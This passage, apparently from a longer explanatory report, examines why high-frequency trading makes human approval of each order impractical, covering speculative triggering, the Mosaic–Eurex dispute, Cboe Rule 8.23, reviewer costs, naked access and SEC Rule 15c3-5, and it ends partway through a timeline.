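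Co-location also moved the trading program physically away from the people responsible for it. If a firm's computer in New Jersey needed approval from someone in Chicago before trading, the request and reply would take about eight milliseconds to travel, even if that person responded instantly.

### Inside the firm's machine

An ordinary computer receives a message through a network card, copies it into memory and waits for its processor to run the trading program. The program decodes the message, decides what to do and writes an order, which goes back out by the same route. Even with careful programming, this takes microseconds.

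A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. A trading firm can build its rule into the circuits and connect them to the network cable, so messages don't have to pass through a processor. According to Global Trading's *The need for speed*, these chips have cut response times to tens of nanoseconds and become the industry standard. Firms trying to reach ten nanoseconds now design their own chips. The figures come largely from companies that sell such equipment. Stephane Tyc of McKay Brothers, which sells microwave links, sees more to gain from faster data transmission: "An FPGA might buy you nanoseconds; good transport can buy you milliseconds."

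Part of the gain comes from not waiting for the end of the message. On a line that carries ten gigabits a second, each byte takes 0.8 nanoseconds to arrive. With invented sizes and a chip that needs ten nanoseconds to respond, it works like this:

1. A market message of 100 bytes starts to arrive. The whole of it will take 80 nanoseconds.
2. The new price is in the 40th byte, which arrives after 32 nanoseconds.
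3. A chip that waits for the complete message starts sending its order after 90 nanoseconds.
4. A chip that acts on the price as soon as it can read it starts after 42, while nearly half of the message is still on its way.

A chip that acts before the whole message arrives runs a small risk, because the bytes that would reveal a transmission error come at the end. Firms later added automatic risk checks to similar chips.

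Most trading isn't this fast. Global Trading examined 2.3 billion orders in futures on the DAX, an index of large German companies, and found that the share modified within a millisecond rose from 11 percent in 2019 to just over 17 percent in 2024.

### At the gateway: orders that start before the news

An order reaching the exchange passes through a network switch and a gateway computer before it gets to the matching engine. If the time this takes varies randomly by a microsecond, a lead of a few nanoseconds is worth very little, but if it is the same for every order, the first to arrive reaches the matching engine first. Exchanges have generally worked to make their systems more predictable, which has made each nanosecond more valuable. Tyc told Global Trading that some venues had instead added randomness on purpose.

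Some firms also learn of a trade before others because, as Laughlin and colleagues point out, an exchange notifies the two parties before it notifies the public. A firm whose order has just traded in Chicago may therefore be able to send a message to New Jersey before its rivals know that the price has changed.

With speculative triggering, firms go further and start sending an order before they have decided whether to trade. Jonas Ullmann, chief operating officer of Eurex, Europe's largest derivatives exchange, told Global Trading that they do this before fully processing the incoming market data. Much of the beginning of an order is the same regardless of that data, so the chip sends this part while it is still reading. If the data justifies a trade, the chip completes the order. If not, it addresses the message to what Eurex calls a "discard IP", and a switch discards it before it reaches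 the trading system. The address comes near the start of the message, so the chip has very little time to process the data before it must set the address.

No person or program has decided to send such an order when it begins to leave the firm's machine, but people have approved the circuit's design and the rule it will apply.

### The dispute between Mosaic and Eurex

Mosaic Finance, a high-frequency trading firm in Paris, alleges that some of its rivals at Eurex have taken speculative triggering well beyond what the rules allow. Data at the exchange travels in Ethernet frames, each preceded by a fixed pattern called the preamble and a marker that shows where the content starts. Eurex allows 30,000 frames a second on each line, or one every 33 microseconds. A firm that wanted to always have an order partly sent, ready to complete within nanoseconds, would need to send far more frames than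 that.

Mosaic says its rivals got round the limit by sending malformed fragments, which Eurex's monitoring did not count. They allegedly sent millions of these a second, each containing only the opening of a frame. When real news arrived, they could use the latest fragment as the opening of an order, so according to Mosaic the order could receive a timestamp slightly earlier than the news it was responding to. Mosaic calls this "corrupt speculative triggering".

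Mosaic puts the advantage at 3.2 nanoseconds, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*. Light travels less than a metre in that time. Mosaic says it tried the method itself over ten sessions in April and May 2024, and that its share of races won in DAX futures rose from 7 to 28 percent. Extrapolating to all its strategies, it estimated the lost revenue at €75 million a year.

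Eurex rejects the allegation. It permits what it calls advanced speculative triggering, and says continuous monitoring has found no abuse. It also argues that the bytes before a frame are not part of the frame, so its limit on frames does not apply to them. Vincent Akkermans, who worked with pioneers of the technique at the trading firm Optiver until 2018, told Global Trading he would be surprised if an exchange failed to notice large amounts of invalid traffic. He added that he was not a network engineer.

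There is reason for some caution about Mosaic's numbers, because they come from its own tests and it has a great deal to gain from the complaint. A later Global Trading article, *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, gives a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds and losses to market participants of up to €100 million. The higher gain is at least physically plausible, because the preamble and marker together are eight bytes long and take exactly 6.4 nanoseconds to send at ten gigabits a second. A fourfold improvement from such a small lead is also plausible if the fastest firms finish within a few nanoseconds of one another. None of this shows that rivals were using the technique, or how often.

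In December 2024 an administrative court in Wiesbaden dismissed Mosaic's attempt to make the state exchange supervisor intervene. The court held that the supervisor acts only in the public interest, so a single firm could not compel it to act. The court did not rule on the substance. Mosaic complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority in February 2025. In January 2026, Global Trading was still reporting Mosaic's accusations that the supervisor had failed to do its job.

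Meanwhile, Eurex told clients in a circular that from 20 April 2026 its limit would cover Ethernet packets instead of frames, including unusual patterns at the lowest level of the connection. The thresholds stayed at 30,000 a second and 600,000 a minute. Market participants told Global Trading that the change would shut down the disputed technique. Eurex said it was not prohibiting advanced speculative triggering, only improving its monitoring and bringing more network patterns explicitly within the limit. Given that wording, the old limit probably had a gap, but this does not prove that anyone used it.

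### Rules elsewhere

Global Trading reported in January 2026 that the NYSE had taken a tougher stance than Eurex. By February it listed the NYSE, Hong Kong's exchange and Cboe, a large American options exchange, among those that had clarified a ban.

Cboe's proposed Rule 8.23, filed on 20 January 2026 and published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), would forbid members to submit intentionally incomplete, corrupted or malformed data. It would also forbid them to make a practice of reducing latency by sending messages that cannot lead to a trade or a cancellation, or of preventing messages from reaching the exchange's gateway. This last ban seems to cover even the orderly form of speculative triggering, in which a firm sends its unwanted orders to a discard address. Eurex provides such an address for this purpose.

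Cboe presented the rule as a restatement of existing policy, and had issued a circular on the subject in March 2022. But the SEC suspended the rule on 20 March 2026 and invited public comment. According to Katten's *SEC Hits Pause on Cboe’s New Disruptive Trading Rule*, the objections were mostly about procedure and drafting. Trade associations and the high-frequency firm Virtu complained that the rule contained more than 30 items, made substantive changes without consultation and used vague language. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of whether the SEC considers malformed messages acceptable.

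Some objectors also feared that the ban on messages sent to reduce latency would catch innocent behaviour. Cboe said it would consider explicitly requiring intent, but refused to allow messages meant to save time rather than to trade, according to the law firm Katten's *Cboe Defends Proposed Disruptive Trading Rule in Response to Industry Pushback*. Katten read this as a strict prohibition that would extend to "warming the pipes", or sending messages just to keep a connection ready.

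On 30 July 2026 the SEC extended its deadline for deciding on Rule 8.23 (*Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action*, 2026), and Cboe still listed the rule as pending in early August. The delay may not give firms much freedom, because Cboe maintains that its general rule on fair dealing already forbids nearly all of this conduct. Katten warned that Cboe could bring disciplinary cases under that general rule even if the SEC rejects Rule 8.23.

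## What a human check costs in time and money

Human approval delays each order and limits how many a firm can send in an hour. A firm with too many orders for its staff to read can hire more people, but that doesn't shorten the delay, because someone still has to read each order before it goes out.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used exchange messages from London to find races for stale quotes in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Each share had about one race a minute, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. A reviewer assigned to one share would have most of a minute to think between races but would be too slow to win any of them.

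### How quickly a person can respond

In the simplest test of reaction time, a person presses a button as soon as something appears on a screen. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, gave this test to 1,469 New Zealand volunteers aged 18 to 65. The average was 231 milliseconds, including about 18 milliseconds of delay from the screen and mouse. The 18-to-24 group averaged 218 milliseconds, so hiring younger reviewers would save very little time. Results from other large studies listed in the paper range from 233 to 397 milliseconds.

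Approving an order also involves a choice. In Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice reaction time task*, volunteers from the same group pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. They took 550 milliseconds on average and got about one answer in fifteen wrong. The test sped up as they answered correctly, which made mistakes more likely, but a reviewer with a queue of orders would be under similar pressure.

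| What the person does | Time | Length compared with a race of 5–10 microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that something has appeared (estimated) | 131 milliseconds | 13,000–26,000 times |
| Presses a button when it appears | 231 milliseconds | 23,000–46,000 times |
| Chooses between two buttons | 550 milliseconds | 55,000–110,000 times |
| Reads an order (assumed) | 2 seconds | 200,000–400,000 times |

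A person takes about 250 milliseconds to react, which is 25,000 to 50,000 times as long as the most common races, which last 5 to 10 microseconds. If we slowed everything down until a ten-microsecond race took one second, the reaction would take almost seven hours. Some races last longer, but even one a thousand times as long would be over before anyone noticed it.

### Delays that only machines notice

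American exchanges send their best prices and their trades to two central processors, which combine them into a public feed. Firms that want the data sooner buy it directly from each exchange. *How Rigged Are Stock Markets?* (Bartlett and McCrary, 2016) measured how far the public feed lagged, using 385 million trades and 6.2 billion quote updates in the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index between August 2015 and June 2016.

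A new quote took an average of 1.13 milliseconds to get from the exchange's matching engine to publication. "How Rigged Are Stock Markets?" calls this delay "virtually non-existent for any human trader", and it is about one two-hundredth of the time a person needs to press a button. It is also more than a hundred times as long as a typical London race, so a firm that relied on the public feed would react far too late. Trades took longer to publish, at 22.84 milliseconds on average, largely because nearly a third of them happened away from the exchanges. Trades on the exchanges averaged under one millisecond.

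Exchanges had to keep their clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds, which was too coarse to time a race between traders. Just under one percent of quote updates had timestamps implying that the processor had published them before they happened.

The slow feed did little harm to investors. In about 97 percent of trades, the best prices on the public feed matched the exchanges' actual best prices at that moment. When they differed, buyers and sellers who accepted a standing offer usually did better at the outdated public price. For example, a buyer could still pay the price from before earlier buyers pushed it up. The firms that had posted those offers lost about $11 million on more than $4 trillion of trades, or less than $3 per $1 million traded. Bartlett and McCrary conclude that stale prices on the public feed play at most a small part in the race for speed. They do not rule out other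 kinds of latency arbitrage, such as the trade between Chicago and New York.

### Price moves that nobody could interrupt

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) argued that trading had moved from a mix of people and machines to a phase in which, over very short periods, only machines took part. They cited 18,520 sudden price moves in American shares between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price ticked at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. They suggested that trading programs reacting to each other might have caused these moves.

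A mini flash crash can last up to 1.5 seconds, which is enough time for a person to press several buttons. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 of these crashes from four turbulent months and found that they lasted 413 milliseconds on average. In that time a person can notice the move and press a button, but can't choose between two buttons.

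Golub and his co-authors also reject the explanation. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6 percent, in less than 400 milliseconds and then went straight back up. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as intermarket sweep orders. American rules normally stop an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader who uses a sweep order takes responsibility for sending orders to the exchanges showing better prices, so the first exchange can execute its part at once. But the rules protect only the best price on each exchange. Once those have been taken, the rest of a large order can execute on one exchange at much worse prices while better ones remain available elsewhere.

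Golub and colleagues attributed 68 percent of the moves to sweep orders and could not classify another 28 percent. The sweep-order mark shows how a trader sent an order, but not whether a person or a program decided to send it. A run of marked trades may also have come from more than one trader.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, reached a similar conclusion from 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 percent of them, the best quote jumped by at least half a percent in a single step. They attributed each of these jumps to one large order, which a person could have sent. Their data recorded times only to the second, so they had to infer what happened within each second.

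Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the work with much finer timestamps for 100 heavily traded shares in each of 2014 and 2021. Large single jumps were still common. But the biggest jumps tended to follow relatively little trading, and the spread usually widened beforehand, so a shortage of standing offers seems to matter more than the size of the order. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from the 492 events on 28 January 2021, during a short squeeze (a rush by investors who had bet against a share to buy it back), and 444 of those were in American Airlines.

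On this evidence, Johnson and colleagues were probably wrong that machines reacting to each other were the main cause. They were right that nobody can step in once such a move has started, but that has limited bearing on approval, which happens before an order goes out. A reviewer could spend ten minutes reading a single order for 86,000 shares before it goes out and causes a crash. But if hundreds of small orders and cancellations cause the crash, the reviewer might find nothing wrong with any of them.

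### How many reviewers a firm would need

When it adopted its rule on brokers' automatic checks, the SEC (2010) noted that a trading program could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If each order took a person two seconds to review, reviewing 1,000 orders a second would require 2,000 people working at once.

Two seconds is a guess, and not a generous one for checking the account, the credit, the size and the price. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

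| Orders sent | 0.55 seconds each | 2 seconds each | 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a minute | 1 person | 1 person | 1 person |
| Ten a second | 6 | 20 | 300 |
| 1,000 a second | 550 | 2,000 | 30,000 |

The volunteers took 0.55 seconds to tell a blue P from other letters. Even at that speed, with no pause between orders, checking every order the program sends would take 550 people.

If a program sends 1,000 orders a second only in bursts, the firm could employ fewer reviewers and let the orders queue. Twenty reviewers who each take two seconds per order can check ten orders a second, so they would need 100 seconds to clear a one-second burst. The firm would save on wages, but its orders would be delayed even longer.

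The load is heavy between bursts too. Quote updates in Bartlett and McCrary's data averaged roughly 40 a second for each stock over the hours they studied. Approving all of them at two seconds each would take about 80 people per stock. The updates came from many firms, so no single firm would have to employ all 80, but the count leaves out orders that did not affect an exchange's best price.

A firm could have software send only unusual orders to a person. If the software flagged one order in 1,000, two people could review those from the busiest program in the table. But the other 999 would go out on advance approval, so a person would no longer approve each order.

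The wage cost per trade depends on how many orders a firm sends for each trade it makes. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, two seconds of attention costs about two cents. A market maker that earns one cent a share on a 100-share trade takes in a dollar, so it could easily pay two cents per trade. But if it constantly posts and withdraws offers, sending 45 orders for every one that trades, the reviews cost the whole dollar. At the same wage, the 2,000 people in the table would cost $80,000 an hour.

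### What waiting costs in a race

Even if human reviewers worked for free, a firm that waited for their approval would lose the race. In the hypothetical market used earlier to explain sniping, ten firms compete for $400 an hour, which investors pay through a two-cent spread.

A sniper that waits for approval wins nothing and might as well leave the race. It loses no profit by leaving if it was only breaking even, but if only six firms can enter the market, it gives up about $27 an hour in profit.

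A market maker is in more trouble, because its offers are still standing in the book while it waits:

| Per hour | A program cancels stale quotes | A person approves each cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Income from investors | $400 | $400 |
| Losses to snipers | $360 | $400 |
| Left to pay for equipment and staff | $40 | $0 |

In the model, a market maker that waits for a person to approve its cancellations earns L × s/2 − X, which is zero, before paying the reviewer.

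To stay in business, the market maker has to widen its spread. Suppose it gives up its fast equipment and employs one reviewer at $40 an hour. If half the spread is h cents, investors would pay it 400 × h dollars an hour and snipers would take 100 × (5 − h). The difference covers the reviewer's wage when h is 1.08, so the spread only has to rise from 2 cents to 2.16.

Under price-time priority, though, all 400 investors go to a rival that still offers the two-cent spread. The market maker with the reviewer has no customers, but its offer is still in the book. When the value of the share jumps by five cents, snipers take that offer as well as the rival's. The market maker with the reviewer loses 3.92 cents on each of 100 shares, 100 times an hour, or $392 an hour, with no income to offset the loss. On a real exchange where prices move in whole cents, it would have to quote a price at least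 a cent worse than its rival's.

All of this assumes that the firm's rivals don't wait. Approval is ruinous for a firm that adopts it alone, but if every firm had to get a person's approval for every message, the firm with the quickest reviewer would win the race. The prize would still be about $400, just as it is when every firm gets faster, and firms would spend it on reviewers as well as cables. Investors would miss some trades while reviewers were reading, but the model gives no reason to expect the spread to rise much.

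### Why cancellations are harder than purchases

Holding back a purchase for review works as a safety measure because the firm's position stays the same while the reviewer decides, though it may miss a profit. Delaying a cancellation is risky because the existing offer stays open. In the earlier SPY example, anyone could accept the stale offer while a reviewer considered whether to withdraw it, and the firm would lose $125 even if the reviewer made no mistake.

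A firm might therefore have people approve its new offers and let a program cancel them. This removes the worst of the risk, but new offers can also become out of date while they wait for approval. In the example market, the value jumps every 36 seconds on average, so an offer that waits two seconds has about a one-in-eighteen chance of being out of date before it reaches the exchange. The program would then have to cancel it immediately, or hold it back and ask for another approval.

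Automatic cancellation is also safer for the firm than for the market. Henrichs and colleagues think that many sudden price moves begin when traders cancel their offers and leave gaps in the order book, so an ordinary order moves the price a long way. They lacked the full order books needed to confirm this. If they are right, a firm that sensibly cancels an offer makes the next investor's trade riskier, and a reviewer who looked only at the firm's own position would always approve the cancellation.

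### Where approval is still affordable

People can still approve orders where few are placed and nobody gains by getting one in a moment earlier. The cases below are inferred from the model and have not been measured.

The client in the first section, who wanted 500 shares at about $20 each, would lose nothing on average if her broker spent two seconds checking her order, unless she was responding to news that faster traders had also seen. If the price typically moves by 1.5 percent over a trading day, it typically moves by about 0.014 percent in two seconds, because typical moves grow with the square root of time. On her $10,010 purchase this is about $1.40, which is as likely to go in her favour as against her. She already pays five dollars for her half of the spread.

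A human check costs even less relative to the value of a large negotiated trade. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour costs less than seven dollars, a trivial amount on a $10 million block of shares. The buyer and seller can also agree to give each other time, and neither has to leave an offer in a public order book where a stranger's computer can take it. A firm offer is still risky if the other side can wait to see which way the market moves, so whoever names a price will want a short deadline or the right to reconsider.

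When a bond trades only a few times a day, one person can read every order, and a dealer can quote a price when a customer asks. But the bond's value can still change whenever interest rates do, so a dealer who posted a firm price on an electronic market would need to withdraw it quickly, even if nobody had traded the bond all week. Human approval adds little time or expense only as long as the dealer can review a request before being bound by it.

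In a scheduled auction, the exchange collects orders until a fixed time and then executes them together at one price. If arrival time doesn't affect who trades, an order that arrives an hour before the deadline does as well as one that arrives a microsecond before it. A person can therefore approve an order in the morning for an afternoon auction. The trader risks news coming out in between, but can reduce that risk by setting a limit price or by waiting until closer to the deadline.

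However, the auctions have to be far enough apart for a person to review each order. The 2013 draft by Budish, Cramton and Shim gave one auction every second as an example. That interval would make a lead of a few microseconds almost worthless, but it would give a reviewer barely enough time to choose between two buttons and not enough to read the order.

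## Naked access: how brokers came to drop automated checks too

When traders compete over microseconds, a person can't check each order in time, but a computer can compare an order with a credit limit in five or ten microseconds. American brokers ran such checks on the orders that clients sent electronically, but during the 2000s some let their fastest clients skip them. This is the clearest observed case of competition over speed removing a safeguard, because the checks were already automated and were still too slow for those clients.

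### Three routes to the exchange

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so a hedge fund or trading firm that isn't a registered broker has to send its orders under a broker's identity. Each broker has a code, called a market participant identifier, and is legally responsible for every order that carries it, no matter who created the order.

With direct market access, the client's order passes through the broker's computers, which can check and stop it. Sponsored access bypasses those computers, though another system, such as a technology supplier's, may still check the order. Naked access is sponsored access with no check before the order reaches the exchange. The SEC feared that a broker offering naked access might not know what was trading under its own code and would have no way to control it.

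The names can be confusing because futures traders used "direct market access" for what share traders called naked access, according to the Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank.

Lee, an analyst at the Boston consultancy Aite Group, estimated the latency of each route in 2009:

| Route | Latency (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Direct market access | 4,000–8,000 |
| Co-located sponsored access with checks | 550–750 |
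| Sponsored access without checks | 250–350 |

A client could get most of the gain in speed without giving up the checks. At the midpoint of each range, moving from direct access to co-located access with checks saved 5,350 microseconds, and dropping the checks saved another 350. But the advantage went to whoever arrived first, so a co-located client that kept the checks could still lose to a co-located rival that had dropped them.

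The tests account for only part of those 350 microseconds. Lee put a typical set of checks at about 125 microseconds, enough for between 12 and 25 tests, the network connection at 450 and the exchange's gateway at 85. These add up to 660, which is in the range for access with checks. Without the checks, the total would be 535, still far above the 250 to 350 that clients with naked access achieved. Those clients must also have had faster connections, probably because their orders no longer passed through somebody else's risk system. But these figures are industry averages, and nobody timed the same order by both routes.

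Even so, 125 microseconds is more than ten times as long as a typical race in the London data, so a firm that far behind would have lost nearly every race.

### How common it became

Aite estimated that naked access accounted for 9 percent of American share trading in 2005 and 38 percent in 2009, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *“Naked Access” now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). Of these estimates, the SEC cited only the 38 percent when it explained its rule.

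The fourfold rise rests on one consultancy's estimates, and other figures submitted to the SEC or cited by it suggest some caution. Lime Brokerage, which served high-speed traders, put unchecked access at 10 to 38 percent of trading and thought its share of orders was probably much greater. Aite put all sponsored access, with or without checks, at half of American share trading. A Nasdaq executive said in early 2009 that such access involved a small percentage of the exchange's customers but could be more than 15 percent of its volume. Even at the lowest figure for 2009, about one share in ten changed hands through orders that no broker had checked.

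### The defence of naked access

Supporters of naked access said that brokers investigated clients before letting them trade, and that clients ran their own checks, set to the broker's limits. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, told the SEC that a client's technology could be as effective as a broker's. A firm trading its own money has a reason to avoid sending a ruinous order.

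But the broker has to cover any loss the client can't pay. Lime Brokerage (2008) complained to the SEC that the required checks were done by the client, "if they are done at all", and that the client was often outside the SEC's jurisdiction. Many of Lime's own clients were businesses of one or two people, some of which had started in a basement, rather than large firms with risk departments.

A second defence was that exchanges could monitor trading and send brokers a copy of each trade as it happened, so that a broker could step in if it saw something wrong. The SEC (2010) gave a counterexample in its proposal. Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss in September 2009 after another broker, trading through it, went far beyond its credit limits. The exchange had sent alerts during the day, but Southwest failed to respond in time and the trading went on until the close.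 The SEC calculated that a malfunctioning program might send 120,000 orders in two minutes, so it could do much more damage in much less time.

Some traders also objected that the checks would stop good orders. Suppose a client has 45 offers to buy in different order books, each for 100 shares at $20, and expects only one to trade. A test that counts every offer at full value would record a commitment of $90,000, although the client will probably spend $2,000. Lee thought strategies that post and cancel many orders would set off a significant percentage of false alarms. He suggested such trading needed a different kind of check from the one that catches typing errors. The SEC largely accepted this point. Its final rule lets brokers discount unexecuted orders if they have a reasonable model of how many will trade, and the SEC said a test for duplicate orders could be more tolerant for a high-frequency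 trader than for a private investor.

The last argument was that sponsored access helped small firms. It let them reach the exchange quickly without paying for their own direct connections, and pool their trades under one code to earn the exchange's volume discounts. The trading firm Jane Street warned that small brokers could not compete without it. A committee of the American Bar Association said that passing orders through a broker's risk system would make some small firms' trading programs ineffective. The SEC conceded that both might happen, but replied that large brokers would also have to stop offering naked access. This seems a fair reply to the complaint about checks, but less so to the one about cost, because a large firm can more easily afford to become a member and build its own fast system.

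The critics of naked access had commercial interests too. Lime sold market access with checks. FTEN, which sold risk-management software, urged the SEC not to permit access without pre-trade oversight. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* supported the SEC's proposal. The trading firm Knight Capital had commissioned the paper, though its authors kept control of its conclusions. Lee said most of the largest investment banks also opposed naked access. These banks could afford their own fast connections.

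There was also little evidence that naked access had yet caused a disaster, so the case for a ban rested mainly on how much could go wrong and how quickly. The SEC listed several trading errors, including a flood of mistaken orders that briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93 percent in September 2008. But it did not say that the orders had come through naked access, and the same mistake could have got past a badly designed check. Lee saw only a slim chance that a rogue client would increase the risk to the whole financial system.

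### Why careful brokers might give in

According to Lee, access with checks was usually more expensive for the client as well as slower, so brokers that required checks were at a disadvantage. Some brokers still refused to offer naked access, but the SEC warned that without a rule they could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it.

In an invented example of this pressure, a broker earns $1 million a year from a fast client that will leave if it has to accept checks. The broker estimates that without them, there is a one in 200 chance each year of an error costing $50 million. The expected loss is $250,000 a year, so the broker does better by keeping the client. If the broker has only $10 million of capital, it can't lose more than that, and its own expected loss falls to $50,000. The firms it couldn't pay would bear the other $200,000.

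The SEC was making a prediction about brokers that had so far kept their checks. It did not name any broker that had dropped them reluctantly. Clients also pressed brokers for lower fees and volume discounts, but Lee lists lower latency among the main reasons that firms chose sponsored access. The broker Wedbush told the SEC that applying certain checks to every order would encourage firms to use them, by "eliminating the performance or speed differential". This is the same prisoner's dilemma as the race to buy faster cables, except that brokers competed on speed by giving up checks.

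An exchange could not easily solve this alone. In January 2010 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule requiring members to route clients' orders through systems that applied checks before and after trading, according to the Federal Register (2010). The rule covered trading on Nasdaq only, so brokers could still offer naked access to other exchanges. Nasdaq also postponed the rule until 360 days after its approval. Guidance from the NYSE and from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, was mostly advisory. Lee described considerable doubt about whether naked access was legal.

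### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted its own rule, Rule 15c3-5, also called the Market Access Rule, on 3 November 2010 and gave brokers until 14 July 2011 to comply. The rule covers all American exchanges and alternative trading systems, which are markets that brokers run outside the exchanges.

| Clause | What it does |
|---|---|
| (a) | Defines market access to include a broker's trading for itself as well as for clients |
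| (b) | Requires written controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks |
| (c)(1)(i) | Requires controls that reject orders exceeding a preset credit or capital limit |
| (c)(1)(ii) | Requires controls that reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates |
| (c)(2)(i) | Blocks orders that break rules applying before entry, such as a trading halt |
| (c)(2)(ii) | Blocks orders in securities that the client or broker may not trade |
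| (c)(2)(iii) | Limits use of the trading systems to people and accounts the broker has authorised |
| (c)(2)(iv) | Gives surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade |
| (d) | Puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" |
| (e) | Requires regular reviews and a yearly certification by the chief executive |
| (f) | Lets the SEC grant exemptions |

The two tests in clause (c)(1) catch different mistakes. One of the SEC's examples is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders cost $4,000, so a credit limit would treat them the same. A test that compares the order's price with the market price would stop the mistyped one.

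The rule doesn't use the word "automated", but the SEC inferred it from the requirement to prevent bad orders from entering the market by rejecting them. A client's program could run up a large debt before anyone looked at a report, so the rejection had to be automatic and come before the order went out. For the same reason, the SEC wanted brokers to measure a client's exposure by the orders it had sent, without waiting to see which ones traded. An investment bank suggested that brokers count only completed trades, but this would have let the client exceed its limit before the control responded.

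Under clause (d), a broker may buy its risk system from a supplier and even leave it on the supplier's premises, but only the broker may decide to change the settings. The supplier must be independent of the client, because the SEC didn't want clients, in effect, policing themselves. The one exception is that a client who is also a registered broker, and knows the final customer better, can take over some of the regulatory checks in clause (c)(2), such as judging whether an investment suits that customer. The client can't take over the tests for credit and mistaken orders, and the first broker remains responsible for all the checks.

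However, a trading firm that registers as a broker and joins the exchange controls its own checks. It has to follow the rule and answer to the SEC, but its orders don't pass through an outside broker. The bar association's committee predicted that some algorithmic firms would register so they could keep their current strategies.

The SEC acknowledged that the rule would probably increase latency, make trading more expensive and leave fewer offers in the market. Some small firms might have to cut back their algorithmic trading. The SEC estimated that compliance would cost 1,375 brokers a total of $114.4 million initially and $112.9 million a year afterwards. Several brokers thought this much too low, and some expected the technology alone to cost a firm $1 million or $2 million a year. The SEC did not estimate how long the delay would be, but judged that preventing unchecked access justified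 it.

A delay that is the same for every firm doesn't change who arrives first or how much profit there is in sniping. The rule applied to every broker, so it removed the competitive advantage of skipping the check.

The SEC trusted automated tests to catch human mistakes as well as faulty programs. It did not restore human approval of each order, and it never proposed making every firm wait for a reviewer.

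### Competition to make the check faster

The rule sets no limit on how long a check may take, so brokers could still compete by making theirs faster. On the day the SEC adopted it, Lime Brokerage (2010) announced that its full set of checks added less than ten microseconds. Lime was already selling the system as a way to satisfy "both existing and anticipated compliance criteria". Lime's *Trade Execution*, a page advertising its services, reminds traders that the check is mandatory and asks whether their broker takes too long over it.

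These are a seller's claims, and Lime may not have measured its checks the way Lee measured the industry's. If the claims are roughly right, a check that typically took 125 microseconds in 2009 took less than a tenth of that a year later. Slow software may therefore have caused part of the conflict between speed and safety, and brokers had little reason to improve it while clients could avoid it altogether.

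Suppliers have since built checks into field-programmable chips like those that traders use to write orders. As an order passes through the chip, a circuit compares its price and size with stored limits, which can take well under a microsecond.

The worry is that a check this fast has to be simple. Comparing two numbers is easy, but a broker also needs to know how much the client has committed on other exchanges. Fetching the client's latest position from another exchange's data centre 50 km away would take at least 500 microseconds, longer than Lee's entire route takes without checks.

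A broker can avoid the wait by dividing up the client's credit. The SEC gave the example of a client with a total limit of $1 million and access to five markets. The broker may set a limit of $200,000 on each, but it can't raise one market's limit when the client leaves the others unused. Each market's check needs no information from the other markets, and the client can never exceed $1 million in total. But an order for $300,000 on one market fails even if the client has no other orders. A broker that sets generous limits to avoid annoying its clients makes the check less safe, though no slower.

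Exchanges also offer pre-trade checks, and brokers can use them to comply with the rule if they choose the settings themselves. HPR, which supplies risk systems to brokers, objected in a 2023 letter to the SEC that several exchanges' plans for such checks would harm competition.

### What examiners still find

Having a check doesn't guarantee that it will stop a bad order. The rule was already in force when a faulty program at Knight Capital flooded the market with unintended orders in August 2012. FINRA's examiners were still finding defects in 2026, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its yearly oversight report, describes several kinds:

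- Some brokers had no reasonable limits on credit or on mistaken and duplicate orders, or set limits that made no sense for their business.
- Some left certain types of order out of their price checks, including orders that automatically follow the market price.
- Some raised a client's limit during the day without proper approval, or had no procedure for lowering it again.
- Some used a supplier's checks without understanding how they worked, or let an exchange choose the limits.
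- Some relied on several separate systems and never looked at the total, so they could miss a client sending too many messages through different connections.

FINRA doesn't say how many brokers had each problem, so the list can't show whether checks are getting better or worse. FINRA also doesn't blame the race for speed. A broker that never writes down why it chose a limit is probably just careless. Keeping checks fast and simple is a more plausible reason for failing to add up a client's activity across systems, but a broker could also have separate systems because it bought them one at a time.

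Staff at brokers still approve single orders, but only those that a program has held for review. This hold is called a soft block, while a hard block rejects the order outright. FINRA recommends that brokers write down the steps for the review, train traders in when to release an order, and make them record their reasons. It also recommends that a supervisor separately check that the reasons were good.

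## How far speed, rather than cost, volume or regulation, removed approval

Some brokers dropped automatic checks because their fastest clients found them too slow. Speed less clearly explains the end of human approval, because exchanges began taking people out of the handling of orders in the 1960s, decades before traders cared about microseconds. Wages, growing numbers of orders, prices quoted in cents, programs that split up large orders, and new regulations could each have stopped brokers from reading every order, even without a race for speed.

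If approval disappeared before traders competed over milliseconds, that competition can't have removed it, though it might explain why nobody has brought it back.

### The order of events

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1966 | The NYSE starts routing orders for fewer than 100 shares by computer |
| About 1968 | The Pacific Coast exchange executes small orders electronically |
| 1976 | Members' orders start reaching NYSE specialists without passing through the firm's trading desk |
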